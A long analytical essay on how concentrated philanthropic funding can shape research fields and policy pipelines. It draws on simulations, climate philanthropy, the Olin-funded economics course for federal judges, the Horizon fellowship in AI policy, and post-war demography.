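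Unlike a foundation, the company in the simulation profits from a wrong answer. A foundation with good judgement could use the same process to bring a field to the right answer sooner. Even refusing to fund astrology creates a selection effect. The simulation also assumes that the company knows which answer each researcher's method tends to favor, whereas a real funder has to guess from past work.

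A decisive trial eventually corrected the error in the heart-drug case, but AI policy has nothing equivalent. Campos and Schiff point out that catastrophes are rare, and extinction can happen only once, so grantmakers have to judge success by indirect signs. The signs they look for depend on their own views of where the danger lies. A funder could therefore support a mistaken approach for a long time without discovering the error.

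### Five rounds of renewals

To estimate how quickly a main funder can shift a field, imagine 100 honest researchers, half of whom favour licensing AI developers and half making them liable for harm. The funder renews 90 percent of grants in the licensing camp and 70 percent in the liability camp. The researchers who remain train the newcomers, who fill the vacant places in proportion to the number left in each camp.

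After one round, 45 licensing researchers and 35 liability researchers remain. The 20 newcomers divide in the same ratio, making the camps about 56 and 44. Each further round multiplies the ratio of licensing to liability researchers by 0.9/0.7, or 1.29. After five rounds the ratio is (0.9/0.7)⁵ = 3.5, and the licensing camp holds 78 percent of the places. Five rounds of two- or three-year grants would take 10 to 15 years.

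| Assumption | Favoured camp after five rounds |
|---|---|
| Renewals of 90% and 70%, newcomers follow the survivors | 78% |
| Same, but newcomers always divide evenly | 67% |
| Same as the first row, but a neutral second funder decides half the renewals at 80% | 65% |
| Renewals of 90% and 85%, newcomers follow the survivors | 57% |

In the first case, the favoured camp's share keeps growing towards 100 percent. If newcomers come from outside and divide evenly between the camps, its share levels off at 75 percent. Independent recruitment and a second source of money each remove much of the effect.

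This can happen without prejudice, since the funder may sincerely think the licensing proposals are better. But someone who surveyed the field after the fifth round would find 78 percent agreement and might assume that people had been persuaded by argument. Congressional offices that hired fellows from the field would get the same mix of views.

### What a central funder overlooks

Selection can also narrow the range of projects. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* represents a research topic as a hilly landscape on a grid. Each square is a possible project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height is the value of what the project would discover. Researchers work on a square for two to seven years, then apply to move to the highest neighbouring square. A central funder can support about one in five candidates from a pool of these applicants and newcomers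 who start on random squares.

The landscape changes as people explore it. When a project is finished, the value of its square drops to zero, because nobody gains much from making the same discovery twice. A major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill of valuable projects elsewhere.

Avin compared several ways of choosing:

- Peer review funds the most promising projects, but only those within two squares of something researchers have already tried.
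- A lottery picks applicants at random.
- A closed circle renews the original researchers and admits nobody new.
- A mixed rule spends half the money by peer review and half by lottery on projects that reviewers cannot assess.
- An impossible ideal funder knows the true value of every project.

The two-square limit has some empirical support. Avin cites a study of real grant proposals in which reviewers gave the highest scores when about half of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature. Scores fell steeply once more than 70 percent were new.

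The lottery led to more valuable discoveries than peer review over 50 simulated years on grids of 100 by 100 squares or larger. Reviewers kept sending people to hills that earlier work had partly used up. The mixed rule stayed ahead of peer review even when reviewers could see four or five squares away. The ideal funder did only about as well as the lottery on large grids when every kind of change in the landscape was switched on.

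AI policy is probably a large landscape in Avin's sense, since people could study dozens of legal tools in dozens of countries. The lottery's advantage is less likely to apply to AI policy, because every simulated researcher is equally skilled and a random choice therefore never wastes money on an incompetent one. Avin writes that results from one idealised model should not directly shape policy, and that his results do not extend to funders who choose people over projects. He also simulated only one funder, so his results do not show that several would explore more. Several funders probably would explore more if their staff knew different parts of the field, but probably not if they all asked the same advisers.

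### Climate philanthropy and the cap-and-trade bill

American climate funders wrote down their agenda in advance, which makes it easier to compare with what they later funded. In 2006 the Hewlett Foundation and several others hired a consulting firm to plan their giving. The firm's 2007 report, *Design to Win*, urged foundations to triple their climate and energy grants, from $210 million a year to more than $600 million. According to *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet 2018), the foundations then set up ClimateWorks to distribute their money. Between 2008 and 2011 the network gave out more than $368 million, mainly to put a price on carbon emissions and promote renewable energy.

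Just 25 groups received more than half of that money. Nearly all were professional national organisations that analysed policy and negotiated in Washington. Nuclear power, carbon capture, climate adaptation and grassroots organising got little.

No single foundation dominated climate giving as Coefficient dominates AI safety. Kavate and Harris (2021), in *Climate Change and Clean Energy Philanthropy*, found that the ten largest foundations together supplied about half the money. But from 1991 several large foundations concentrated their decisions by giving block grants to the Energy Foundation, whose staff then chose the recipients. This meant applicants had fewer funders to approach, but critics alleged that grantees who questioned the foundation's policy goals were warned they might lose their funding. So even in a field with many donors, a few people can strongly influence which policies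 get studied if the donors all rely on them. The same may be true of AI safety, where many other funders take Coefficient's advice.

Some scholars thought the critics exaggerated. Nisbet cites a 2007 analysis by Delfin and Tang, who found that the Energy Foundation and its allies funded local activists as well as centrist national groups.

The main legislative goal was a cap-and-trade law, which would have limited national emissions and let companies trade permits. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, and it died in 2010. People have explained the failure in several ways:

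- The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that funders and environmental groups had relied on deals among elites and had not built organisations across the country.
- Others blamed the choice of technologies. Many conservatives liked nuclear power and carbon capture, and leaving these out made compromise harder.
- Opponents were rich and well organised. Libertarian-leaning foundations gave free-market and conservative groups more than $550 million in the 2000s, and Tea Party activists pressed several swing-state senators to withdraw their support.
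- Climate policy is a hard sell in any case, because voters pay now for benefits that are distant and global.

Only the first two explanations blame the funders' agenda. Some insiders accepted the first. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (2018), Justin Guay, a climate officer at the Packard Foundation, said funders had been "too technocratic, too top down" and politically naive. An independent review of ClimateWorks called the effort "brilliant" and "an epic failure". The review became public only because WikiLeaks published a board member's hacked emails. But the defeat in the Senate does not prove that the agenda was wrong, because nobody can know how the debate would have gone with different grants.

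Nisbet's counts of later grants are better evidence that an agenda existed. He collected 2,502 grants that 19 large foundations made from 2011 to 2015, worth $567 million according to Axios' *Foundations wary of carbon capture and nukes in climate fight* (2018). About a quarter of the money promoted renewable energy and efficiency, and 27 percent went to communication, media and mobilisation. Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent* reports that less than $2 million went to carbon capture or energy research and development, and nothing to promoting nuclear power. Funders did respond to some of the criticism by giving more to state and city policy, low-income communities and campaigns against the fossil fuel industry.

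These figures cover only foundations that Nisbet chose partly for their record of climate giving and the availability of their data. Governments and companies also pay for nuclear research, so a lack of foundation grants does not mean that nobody studied it. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* notes that the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which helped pay for Nisbet's study, had given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. The foundation therefore had a possible interest in the result, and its grants show that some philanthropic money did reach supporters of nuclear power.

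The years after 2010 do not allow a clean comparison between grantees whose funder changed topics and groups with other funding. The Natural Resources Defense Council turned to federal rules on power plants and the Sierra Club to closing coal plants, but Congress had just become hostile, so both would have needed a new plan whoever funded them. The long neglect of nuclear power is stronger evidence of funders' influence, because it outlasted both the bill and years of criticism. But many environmental activists opposed nuclear power for their own reasons, and the foundations may simply have agreed with them.

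### Which AI policy positions get money

Public grant lists omit rejected proposals, so outsiders cannot compare the proposals Coefficient funded with those it turned down. Nobody appears to have published a count like Nisbet's for AI policy either, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Coefficient's call for governance proposals shows what kinds of work it was looking for. Audits or chip controls would fit easily into the call's six areas, but a public campaign to stop AI development or a study of bias in hiring software would be harder to fit. The call doesn't prove that Coefficient refused to fund anything else, because a funder can pay for other work through other programmes.

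The campaign for a pause in AI development has a longer record. Campos and Schiff trace the dispute over a pause to a technical disagreement. People who think making advanced AI safe is extremely hard tend to want development to stop until someone finds a solution. Others expect language models to become good enough to do much of the safety research, and are more comfortable with the approach of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

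The older research groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were pessimistic about the technical problem. From 2015, influence moved towards people who thought the problem more manageable and expected AI to improve gradually. Campos and Schiff name Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI risk, as one of three central figures in this shift. They write that the foundation's money let it express its strategic preferences through many channels. That fits a selection effect, but Open Philanthropy also helped sustain both older institutes, which it would probably not have done if it wanted to drive out the pessimists.

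Supporters of a pause could also turn to other donors. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for one, had received $10 million from Elon Musk soon after its founding. Jaan Tallinn, who favours speed limits on AI development, was another possible source. Without such donors, funding for the position would have depended much more on Coefficient's opinion of it.

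Less is known about funding for right-of-centre groups. Databases such as Trace sort grants by cause, so someone would have to classify the recipients to count grants by political leaning. Climate funders did eventually make a deliberate effort to support such groups. By 2018 Hewlett was funding the Niskanen Center and the R Street Institute, two free-market think tanks that wanted to tax greenhouse gas emissions.

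The harshest criticism concerns present-day harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that effective altruism was "driving the research agenda" in AI and contributing to a race to build harmful systems. She wrote this just after the collapse of FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors (Gebru 2022, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*).

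Safety money does not appear to have crowded out work on AI's present harms, because that work did not stay small. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that by 2017 a single programme at Harvard and MIT on the ethics and governance of AI had raised $26 million from Omidyar Network, the Knight and Hewlett foundations and the investor Reid Hoffman. That was nearly three times the estimate for all AI safety spending that year. Campos and Schiff add that government AI strategies very commonly include long sections on ethics.

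Publication counts support the same conclusion. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics, 2,874 purely on safety and 609 on both. Two of the conferences specialise in ethics, which may raise the ethics count, and most of the papers are technical. Even so, the nearly equal counts are evidence against the idea that safety funders set the agenda for all research on AI's harms.

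The same study found that the two communities seldom work together. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within a single community, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for over 85 percent of the connections between the two. Separate funders may be part of the reason, although the study did not examine funding.

The largest recent commitment from outside the safety movement came from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network. In October 2025 it announced $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. That averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expected to give in 2026 but as much as Macroscopic or Astralis. Omidyar Network has supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion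 to a for-profit company.

A few organisations take money from both sides. EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI systems make decisions, has received grants from Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network. This makes it easier for EleutherAI than for most organisations to choose topics that only one of the two funders likes.

### Whether funders led or followed

Defenders of the main funder reply that it followed researchers' judgement about what mattered. The history partly supports them. MIRI was founded in 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, before Open Philanthropy made its first grants to the field in 2015. By then, people at the two institutes had worked out many of the ideas that safety researchers still use. The turn to policy came after the release of ChatGPT, when officials and journalists were asking for advice, so researchers and funders had the same reason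 to change direction.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) gives a more critical account of how these ideas spread. Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's research papers, forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and extinction risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In their account, recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, find the forums, take the career advice, and then work for an AI company while reading the community's papers.

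Ahmed and colleagues' study is best read as a history of the field around the time of ChatGPT's release. It focuses heavily on the money that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave the community in 2022. The fund closed within a year, and the study described the community as "still going strong". That is some evidence that the culture did not depend on any one donor, although Open Philanthropy remained a donor. The study did not compare the community with a similar one that had different funders, so it cannot show how much the funding shaped the culture. It also appeared in a journal issue that had a critical purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

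*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten technical alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Ten papers coded by one person cannot give a precise rate, and the statistical upper limit on the share citing such checks was about 28 percent. But if independent checks are that rare, the field has few ways to discover that its funders backed the wrong approach.

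The reply that funders followed researchers works well against a charge of bribery and fairly well against the claim that grants changed people's minds, but it is much weaker against the selection effect. The drug companies followed researchers' judgement too, since Morganroth believed in the quick test before they paid him. Their choice to follow him rather than Lown was what mattered. AI safety researchers have disagreed for twenty years about how hard the problem is and whether development should stop, so any funder has to decide which of them to follow.

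Coefficient could make this much easier to study by letting outside researchers see the policy proposals it has turned down. They could then check whether it rejected some positions more often than others when the proposals were of similar quality, and whether rejected applicants found other money or left the field.

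## How funded training and fellowships place people in government

A funder that affects whose research continues also affects who later advises officials, because governments recruit from the fields that foundations support. A personnel pipeline (funded training, fellowships and placements that lead people into government, think tanks and universities) can influence policy through selection, persuasion or access:

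- Selection means that a programme chooses people who already agree with its funder.
- Persuasion means that the training changes people's views.
- Access means that people get jobs close to decisions that they would not have got otherwise, whatever their views.

Suppose that 40 percent of qualified people favour licensing AI developers. A fellowship takes 100 people, 60 of whom favour licensing, and its training persuades five more. It also raises the number of them who get government jobs from 30 to 90. The number of licensing supporters in government then rises from 18 (60 percent of 30) to about 58 (65 percent of 90). Access accounts for 24 of the roughly 40 extra supporters, because 40 percent of the 60 additional people would favour licensing if their views were typical. Selection accounts for 12, and persuasion for four or five. The other 36 people with typical views would not favour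 licensing, so access alone adds expertise without shifting the balance of opinion towards the funder's view.

The clearest evidence of persuasion comes from a course that taught economics to American federal judges. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) measured how judges' decisions changed after they attended. The course was part of a much larger effort to bring economics into American law, and the John M. Olin Foundation was one of that effort's main backers.

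### The Olin Foundation and law and economics

Scholars of law and economics judge legal rules by their costs and incentives. In negligence cases, for example, they hold that a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of a loss without it multiplied by the size of that loss. In criminal law, the same approach treats a sentence as a price, so a harsher sentence can make up for a low chance of catching offenders. Ash and colleagues point out that these ideas were within mainstream economics. They appealed to conservatives because many early scholars in the field used them to criticise regulation, union protections and antitrust law.

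The Olin Foundation made its first grant for law and economics in 1974, the same year Henry Manne, a law professor, opened the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami. From 1977 to 2002 the foundation spent more than $68 million on the field. Philanthropy Roundtable gives a similar total, with about $50 million for scholarship within law schools and $20 million for individual research and special programmes. The foundation started with scholarships and later concentrated on professors and centres at leading universities, including Harvard, Yale, Chicago and Stanford.

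The political scientist Steven Teles describes a good deal of trial and error in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). In the 1970s, conservative donors and companies paid for law firms to oppose liberal public-interest groups in court. Most of these firms achieved little. They depended on local businesses, which limited the cases they could take, and had weak ties to the law schools that produced judges and senior officials. Donors later supported firms less dependent on business and worked harder to win arguments inside the legal profession.

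Manne also had setbacks. His centre left Miami for Emory University in 1980, then moved to George Mason University, where he became dean of the law school. Olin also funded work at elite law schools. A liberal dean who would have refused money for conservative legal thought could accept a centre for economics because economics was a respected academic subject. Olin could fund scholarship and training without breaching the 1969 tax law's limits on lobbying by foundations.

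Olin was also an early supporter of the Federalist Society, which conservative and libertarian law students founded in 1982. The society organises debates and student chapters, and takes no official position on bills or court cases. It needs little effort to select people, because students who share its outlook are the most likely to join. It then introduces them to judges, professors and officials who can help their careers. Teles thinks these connections explain much of the society's importance. He also warns against attributing the movement's success to a master plan, because its funders made many bad bets and succeeded partly by noticing them.

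### The economics course for judges

Manne's centre ran the Economics Institute for Federal Judges once or twice a year from 1976 until the late 1990s. Almost half of all federal judges attended. The course lasted three weeks at first and later two. The centre paid for a hotel by the beach and invited the judges' families, but classes met six days a week and sometimes ran until ten at night. Judges studied supply and demand, property rights, regulation and basic statistics.

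The lecturers included economists of the right and the left, such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. George Priest, who taught on the course, recalled that the organisers confined the liberal lecturers to unfamiliar topics and that there was not much balance. Many liberal judges still liked the course. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, thanked Manne for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses." Robert Carter, a trial judge who considered himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views" on race and social policy, but he came away weighing the cost of a social good against the gain.

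A simple comparison of judges who attended with judges who did not would be misleading, because the two groups already differed. Ash and colleagues instead compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, using only judges who attended at some point. Their basic equation can be written as:

Decision = judge + court and year + γ × after the course + error

The "judge" term removes each judge's lasting tendencies, and the "court and year" term removes anything that affected every judge on a court in a given year. Courts assign most cases at random, so judges on the same court hear similar cases. γ measures the remaining change after a judge attends the course, compared with colleagues who took it in other years.

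The comparison works only if the year of attendance is unrelated to changes in a judge's views. Admission was first come, first served, and from 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places. Late applicants had to wait for another session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Judges appointed by Republicans were a little more likely to attend, but party did not predict when a judge went.

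The data cover about 200,000 appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 onwards. The estimates below are from Ash and colleagues' October 2024 manuscript of the article, and the 95 percent ranges are calculated from its standard errors.

| Outcome after the course | Estimated change | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies, first six years | +16 points | +3 to +29 |
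| Votes against these agencies, all years | +17 points | +8 to +27 |
| Conservative votes in economic cases, first six years | +30 points | +5 to +56 |
| Conservative votes in economic cases, all years | +5 points | −9 to +19 |
| Prison sentence imposed, all crimes | +6 points | +1 to +12 |
| Prison sentence imposed, drug crimes | +5 points | −5 to +15 |
| Prison sentence imposed, other crimes | +8 points | +2 to +14 |
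| Length of sentence | +20 percent | 0 to +43 percent |

Judges also used more economics language in their opinions, by about a third of a standard deviation in the first six years. This difference had almost vanished by the end of the period, probably because other judges picked up the same ideas elsewhere.

The result for regulatory agencies has some weaknesses. Judges' votes against the agencies already showed a significant trend in the three years before the judges attended, so some may have enrolled because their views were changing. The trend disappears in several variations of the analysis, but Ash and colleagues could not rule out this explanation. The effect also holds only when each judge's year has equal weight, not when busier courts and years count for more. According to the manuscript's appendix, an average of 87 percent of votes went against these agencies, which leaves little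 room for a rise of 16 points. The true effect may be nearer the bottom of the range.

The result for prison sentences holds up under more of these checks. It remains without the weights and when judges who never attended are added to the comparison, but a test could not completely rule out earlier trends.

Some estimates changed a lot between drafts. Crooked Timber's *Law and Economics* (2018) quoted an early draft that credited the course with 28 to 42 percent of the rise in judicial conservatism. In the 2024 manuscript, the figure is about 10 percent. The course had an estimated 5-point effect on conservative votes and 40 percent of appeals judges attended, so it accounts for 2 points of a 20-point rise. But the 5-point estimate has a range from below zero to 19 points, so the course could explain anywhere from none of the rise to more than a third of it. An earlier abstract by Ash and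 colleagues also reported more lenient antitrust rulings, but the antitrust results in the later manuscript are mixed.

Even with these doubts, the study is good evidence that training can change how independent professionals make decisions. Selection cannot easily explain why the same judge would decide differently after training, and the judges did not need help getting into government because they already had jobs for life.

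After the two weeks of lectures, the centre sent judges further material and invited them to later events. Judges appointed by Republicans became more likely to join the Federalist Society after attending, and trial judges who attended seem to have had a better chance of promotion under Republican presidents. Some of the measured effect of the training may therefore come from new friends and career prospects.

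### What the judges' study cannot show about donors

Everyone in the study took a course with similar sponsors. Because no judges took the same course at a university's or the government's expense, the study cannot separate the effect of the donors from the effect of the economics. The judges might have changed just as much if Congress had paid for identical lectures.

The study also cannot separate the effect of Olin's funding from that of other donors. Philanthropy Roundtable credits the foundation with funding economics training for judges, but The Washington Post counted 105 corporate contributors to Manne's programme in 1980, many of them firms that often appeared in court. Philanthropy Roundtable reports that 4,000 sitting judges had taken part in such seminars by 2015. That figure probably includes state judges and judges who took much shorter courses, so the measured effects may not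 apply to most of the 4,000.

Manne told Teles that he had written to eleven large companies for money, stressing antitrust, and soon had $10,000 from each. Yet the evidence of an effect is weakest for antitrust, because the main sample has only about 100 such cases. The clearest effects outside regulation were on prison sentences, which the companies had no obvious reason to care about. The course did not emphasise criminal law either, which suggests that judges applied a general way of thinking to subjects that neither the donors nor the lecturers had chosen. The smaller and uncertain effect for drug crimes fits this, since Friedman and some other economists of his school wanted to legalise drugs.

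Donors decided that the course would exist and chose to support someone whose approach they knew. Ash and colleagues note that a course based on more recent law and economics would be quite different, because the field now relies more on data and on the psychology of how people actually make decisions. A funder can therefore influence officials by choosing which honest experts teach them, without telling the experts what to say.

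### How the Horizon fellowship works

The nearest equivalent in AI policy is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that pays for technology specialists to work in government and think tanks. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped start Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He found that people with technical knowledge were risky hires because they had no policy experience, which few programmes could give them. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he explained that Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship because he had no legal organisation of his own. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the first class in 2022.

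Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the class of 2027, which describes the process in detail:

1. Applicants answer written questions and go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. They need knowledge of a technology such as AI or biotechnology, but no policy experience.
2. From January to March, fellows train part-time and mostly online. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos and analyse policy, then meet experts during a weekend in Washington.
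3. In April and May, fellows choose which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare, and nearly all of them find a place.
4. From about the summer, fellows work full-time for a host that directs and supervises them, while Horizon pays their salary.

Horizon pays its fellows a standard salary of $130,000 a year, up from $105,000 in 2023. Junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, serve for six months at a rate of $78,000 a year. Horizon has also added senior fellows, who typically have 12 or more years of experience and earn at least $190,000 a year. All fellows receive another $20,000 for benefits and professional development.

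Horizon has more than 100 fellows and alumni, and reports that over 90 percent of its alumni went on to full-time policy or government jobs. It has also started other programmes. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) describes one-year posts in federal offices for experienced AI and cybersecurity professionals. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) describes another programme, which supports people such as final-year students looking for a first job and professionals who need money for a 3 to 12 month move into AI policy.

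It is hard to tell who pays for most of this today. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of American tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants, gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another 58 percent came through National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage giving accounts for other people. The filings do not name the original donors, so Horizon's first patron could have supplied anywhere from 39 percent to nearly all of the money.

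Good Ventures' only listed grant is from 2023, and the 2024 filings show $11.5 million from other donors. That would suggest more varied funding if the unnamed donors are independent of Coefficient. Known supporters outside Coefficient's circle, such as the Packard and Maurice Amado foundations, gave much less. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon would refuse money from anyone who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

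### The 2023 dispute over Horizon

In October 2023, Politico brought Horizon to wide attention with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article reported that more than a dozen fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid were working on AI or biosecurity in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three were in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing for AI companies.

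Critics objected to the fellows' views and to who paid them. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias and misinformation. She also thought licensing would protect the leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had financial and personal ties to Open Philanthropy and its main donors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Former congressman David Skaggs called for full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

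Zwetsloot replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even when Horizon was starting up. Levine also thought licensing would burden large companies more than small ones.

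The evidence most awkward for Horizon was a document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. The foundation wrote there that it would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page left out the sentence about shared interests. The 2022 wording suggests that the first round selected for the funder's priorities, although someone can be interested in catastrophic risks without favouring any one policy.

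The senators' offices played down the fellows' influence. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said his fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its AI fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research. These offices had reason to minimise an outsider's role, but their replies also show why a list of placements is a poor measure of influence, since a fellow may draft a bill or spend the year on something else.

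Horizon has since grown several times larger, and its hosts have included the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the House committee on competition with China. Congress has not passed the licensing system that Raji feared, which counts against the more dramatic reading of Politico's headline. Fellows could still have affected which risks their offices discussed.

### Older congressional fellowships

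Outside organisations paid for staff in Congress long before Horizon existed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists and engineers there since 1973, and TechCongress, which places technologists, is also older than Horizon. Zwetsloot and Levine cited these two programmes in their defence. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

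The basic arrangement is much the same, in that an office gets a specialist it does not have to pay. Stretton's rule would therefore also restrict many fellows in older programs. Taken literally, it would stop a physicist paid by a physics society from working on research budgets.

The programmes differ more in who chooses the people. Many scientific societies sponsor their own fellows through the AAAS programme, so no single donor's interests determine the mix of fellows. Horizon started with one main funder and a narrower range of subjects. Congress had few AI specialists, so if that funder's priorities affected the choice of fellows, they could affect a large share of the AI specialists there. The programmes' funding also overlaps a little. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists TechCongress and AAAS among recent Horizon grant recipients, although Horizon's grants to all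 organisations in 2024 totalled only about $147,000.

Nobody appears to have compared the bills or votes of offices that hosted fellows from different programmes. The older fellowships show that outside funding of congressional staff is normal, but not whether it is harmless when one donor supplies most of the money.

### Selection, persuasion and access in AI policy

In AI policy, the strongest evidence is that fellowships give people access to government. Most Horizon fellows start without policy experience, and nearly all find a host. Some hosts keep their fellows on, as the Senate Commerce Committee did when it hired its fellow full-time.

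Access also matters more when an office has few other experts. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is ...* that, as of October, House members appeared to have no staff who worked only on AI. Most staff who handle AI also cover several other subjects. Committee staff usually supply the technical knowledge, and the majority party hires most of them. A fellow with time to read about AI may therefore know more about it than anyone else in the office.

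The 90 percent figure still overstates the fellowship's effect. Horizon looks for people who want public-service careers, and Zwetsloot said in 2023 that it limited pay to avoid attracting people who would not later accept a government salary. Many of its fellows might have found policy jobs anyway. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that all the fellows it interviewed felt Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But those fellows had all won places, and Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers.

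The evidence of selection is weaker. The 2022 wording suggests it for the first class, and a programme that asks for knowledge of AI may attract many people who learned about AI through the safety movement. No published survey compares the views of fellows, rejected applicants and other AI specialists, so it is unclear whether Horizon's fellows are more worried about catastrophe than the people Congress would have hired without the programme. If they are, placing more of them would bring that greater worry into government, even if Horizon never discussed policy with them.

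There is almost no evidence that the Horizon fellowship persuades people. Its training is mainly about how government works, while Manne's judges spent two or three weeks learning a theory they could apply to their cases. Fellows may change their minds during a year in Washington, but their hosts and colleagues have more time to influence them than Horizon does. The study of Manne's judges makes it plausible that training on AI could persuade officials, particularly if a funder began offering them intensive courses on AI risk, but its effect sizes cannot be applied to Horizon.

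Congress could reduce its dependence on outside fellowships by hiring more specialists itself. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who has introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, is recruiting an AI fellow for his personal staff, and Irwin reports that others are expected to do the same. Zwetsloot told Politico in 2023 that he would like permanent experts in every relevant office and hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

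## Did conclusions follow the money in population control and teacher evaluation?

A foundation can train experts and help them into government without telling them what to think. Critics often make the stronger charge of a conclusion effect, that researchers reach different answers because of who pays them. Statisticians look for such an effect by comparing many studies with different funders, but a historian with a single field to examine needs another method. A reasonable test asks whether three things happened:

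1. The field converged on the funder's view.
2. Researchers who disagreed lost support or went unheard.
3. Later evidence went against the view on which the field had converged.

The third condition is needed because good evidence also makes researchers agree. Without this condition, the agreement that smoking causes cancer could be mistaken for a conclusion effect if one foundation had paid for most of the research on smoking.

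A field can meet all three conditions without having a conclusion effect, because honest researchers are sometimes wrong together and a selection effect can produce the same pattern. As an invented example, suppose that 30 percent of foundation-built fields have a conclusion effect, and that 60 percent of those fields and 20 percent of the others meet all three conditions. A field that meets them would then have a 56 percent chance of having the effect (0.18/0.32). Because the conditions can leave this much doubt, it also helps to know whether particular researchers changed their minds after a grant arrived, and what other reasons they had for doing so.

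### How foundations built post-war demography

In the mid-1940s the demographers Frank Notestein, who directed Princeton's Office of Population Research, and his colleague Kingsley Davis set out an influential theory of population growth. As a country modernises, better food and sanitation lower its death rate. Its population grows quickly until city life and industrial jobs make large families a burden and the birth rate falls too. Notestein and Davis thought colonial rule had stalled this process by lowering death rates while holding back industry. They recommended independence and development aid, and did not regard population growth itself as the problem.

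Within a few years both men were recommending birth control programmes. *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World* (Merchant 2021) connects Notestein's change of view with a change of funder. The Rockefeller Foundation made its first grant to his office in 1944 and immediately replaced the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health charity, as the office's largest funder. Social scientists close to the foundation doubted that independence and aid would bring birth rates down. By 1948 Notestein was arguing that population growth kept farming countries poor, and he no longer included colonialism in his explanation. In 1952 he and John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council, a nonprofit that supported family planning abroad and research on contraception and population.

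The Ford Foundation entered the field more casually. It made grants to the council in 1954 and 1957. Harkavy writes in *The Population Movement Flourishes*, an insider's history, that the officers responsible apparently did not find the work memorable. By the 1960s Ford was the council's main sponsor.

Ford also paid for much of the field's growth in universities. Only three American graduate programmes taught demography in 1950, but seven more opened between 1951 and 1961 and another nine by 1967 (Greenhalgh 1996, *The Social Construction of Population Science*). Ford wanted action more than pure research. It justified its grant to the University of Michigan by citing the need for trained demographers as more countries adopted population control policies.

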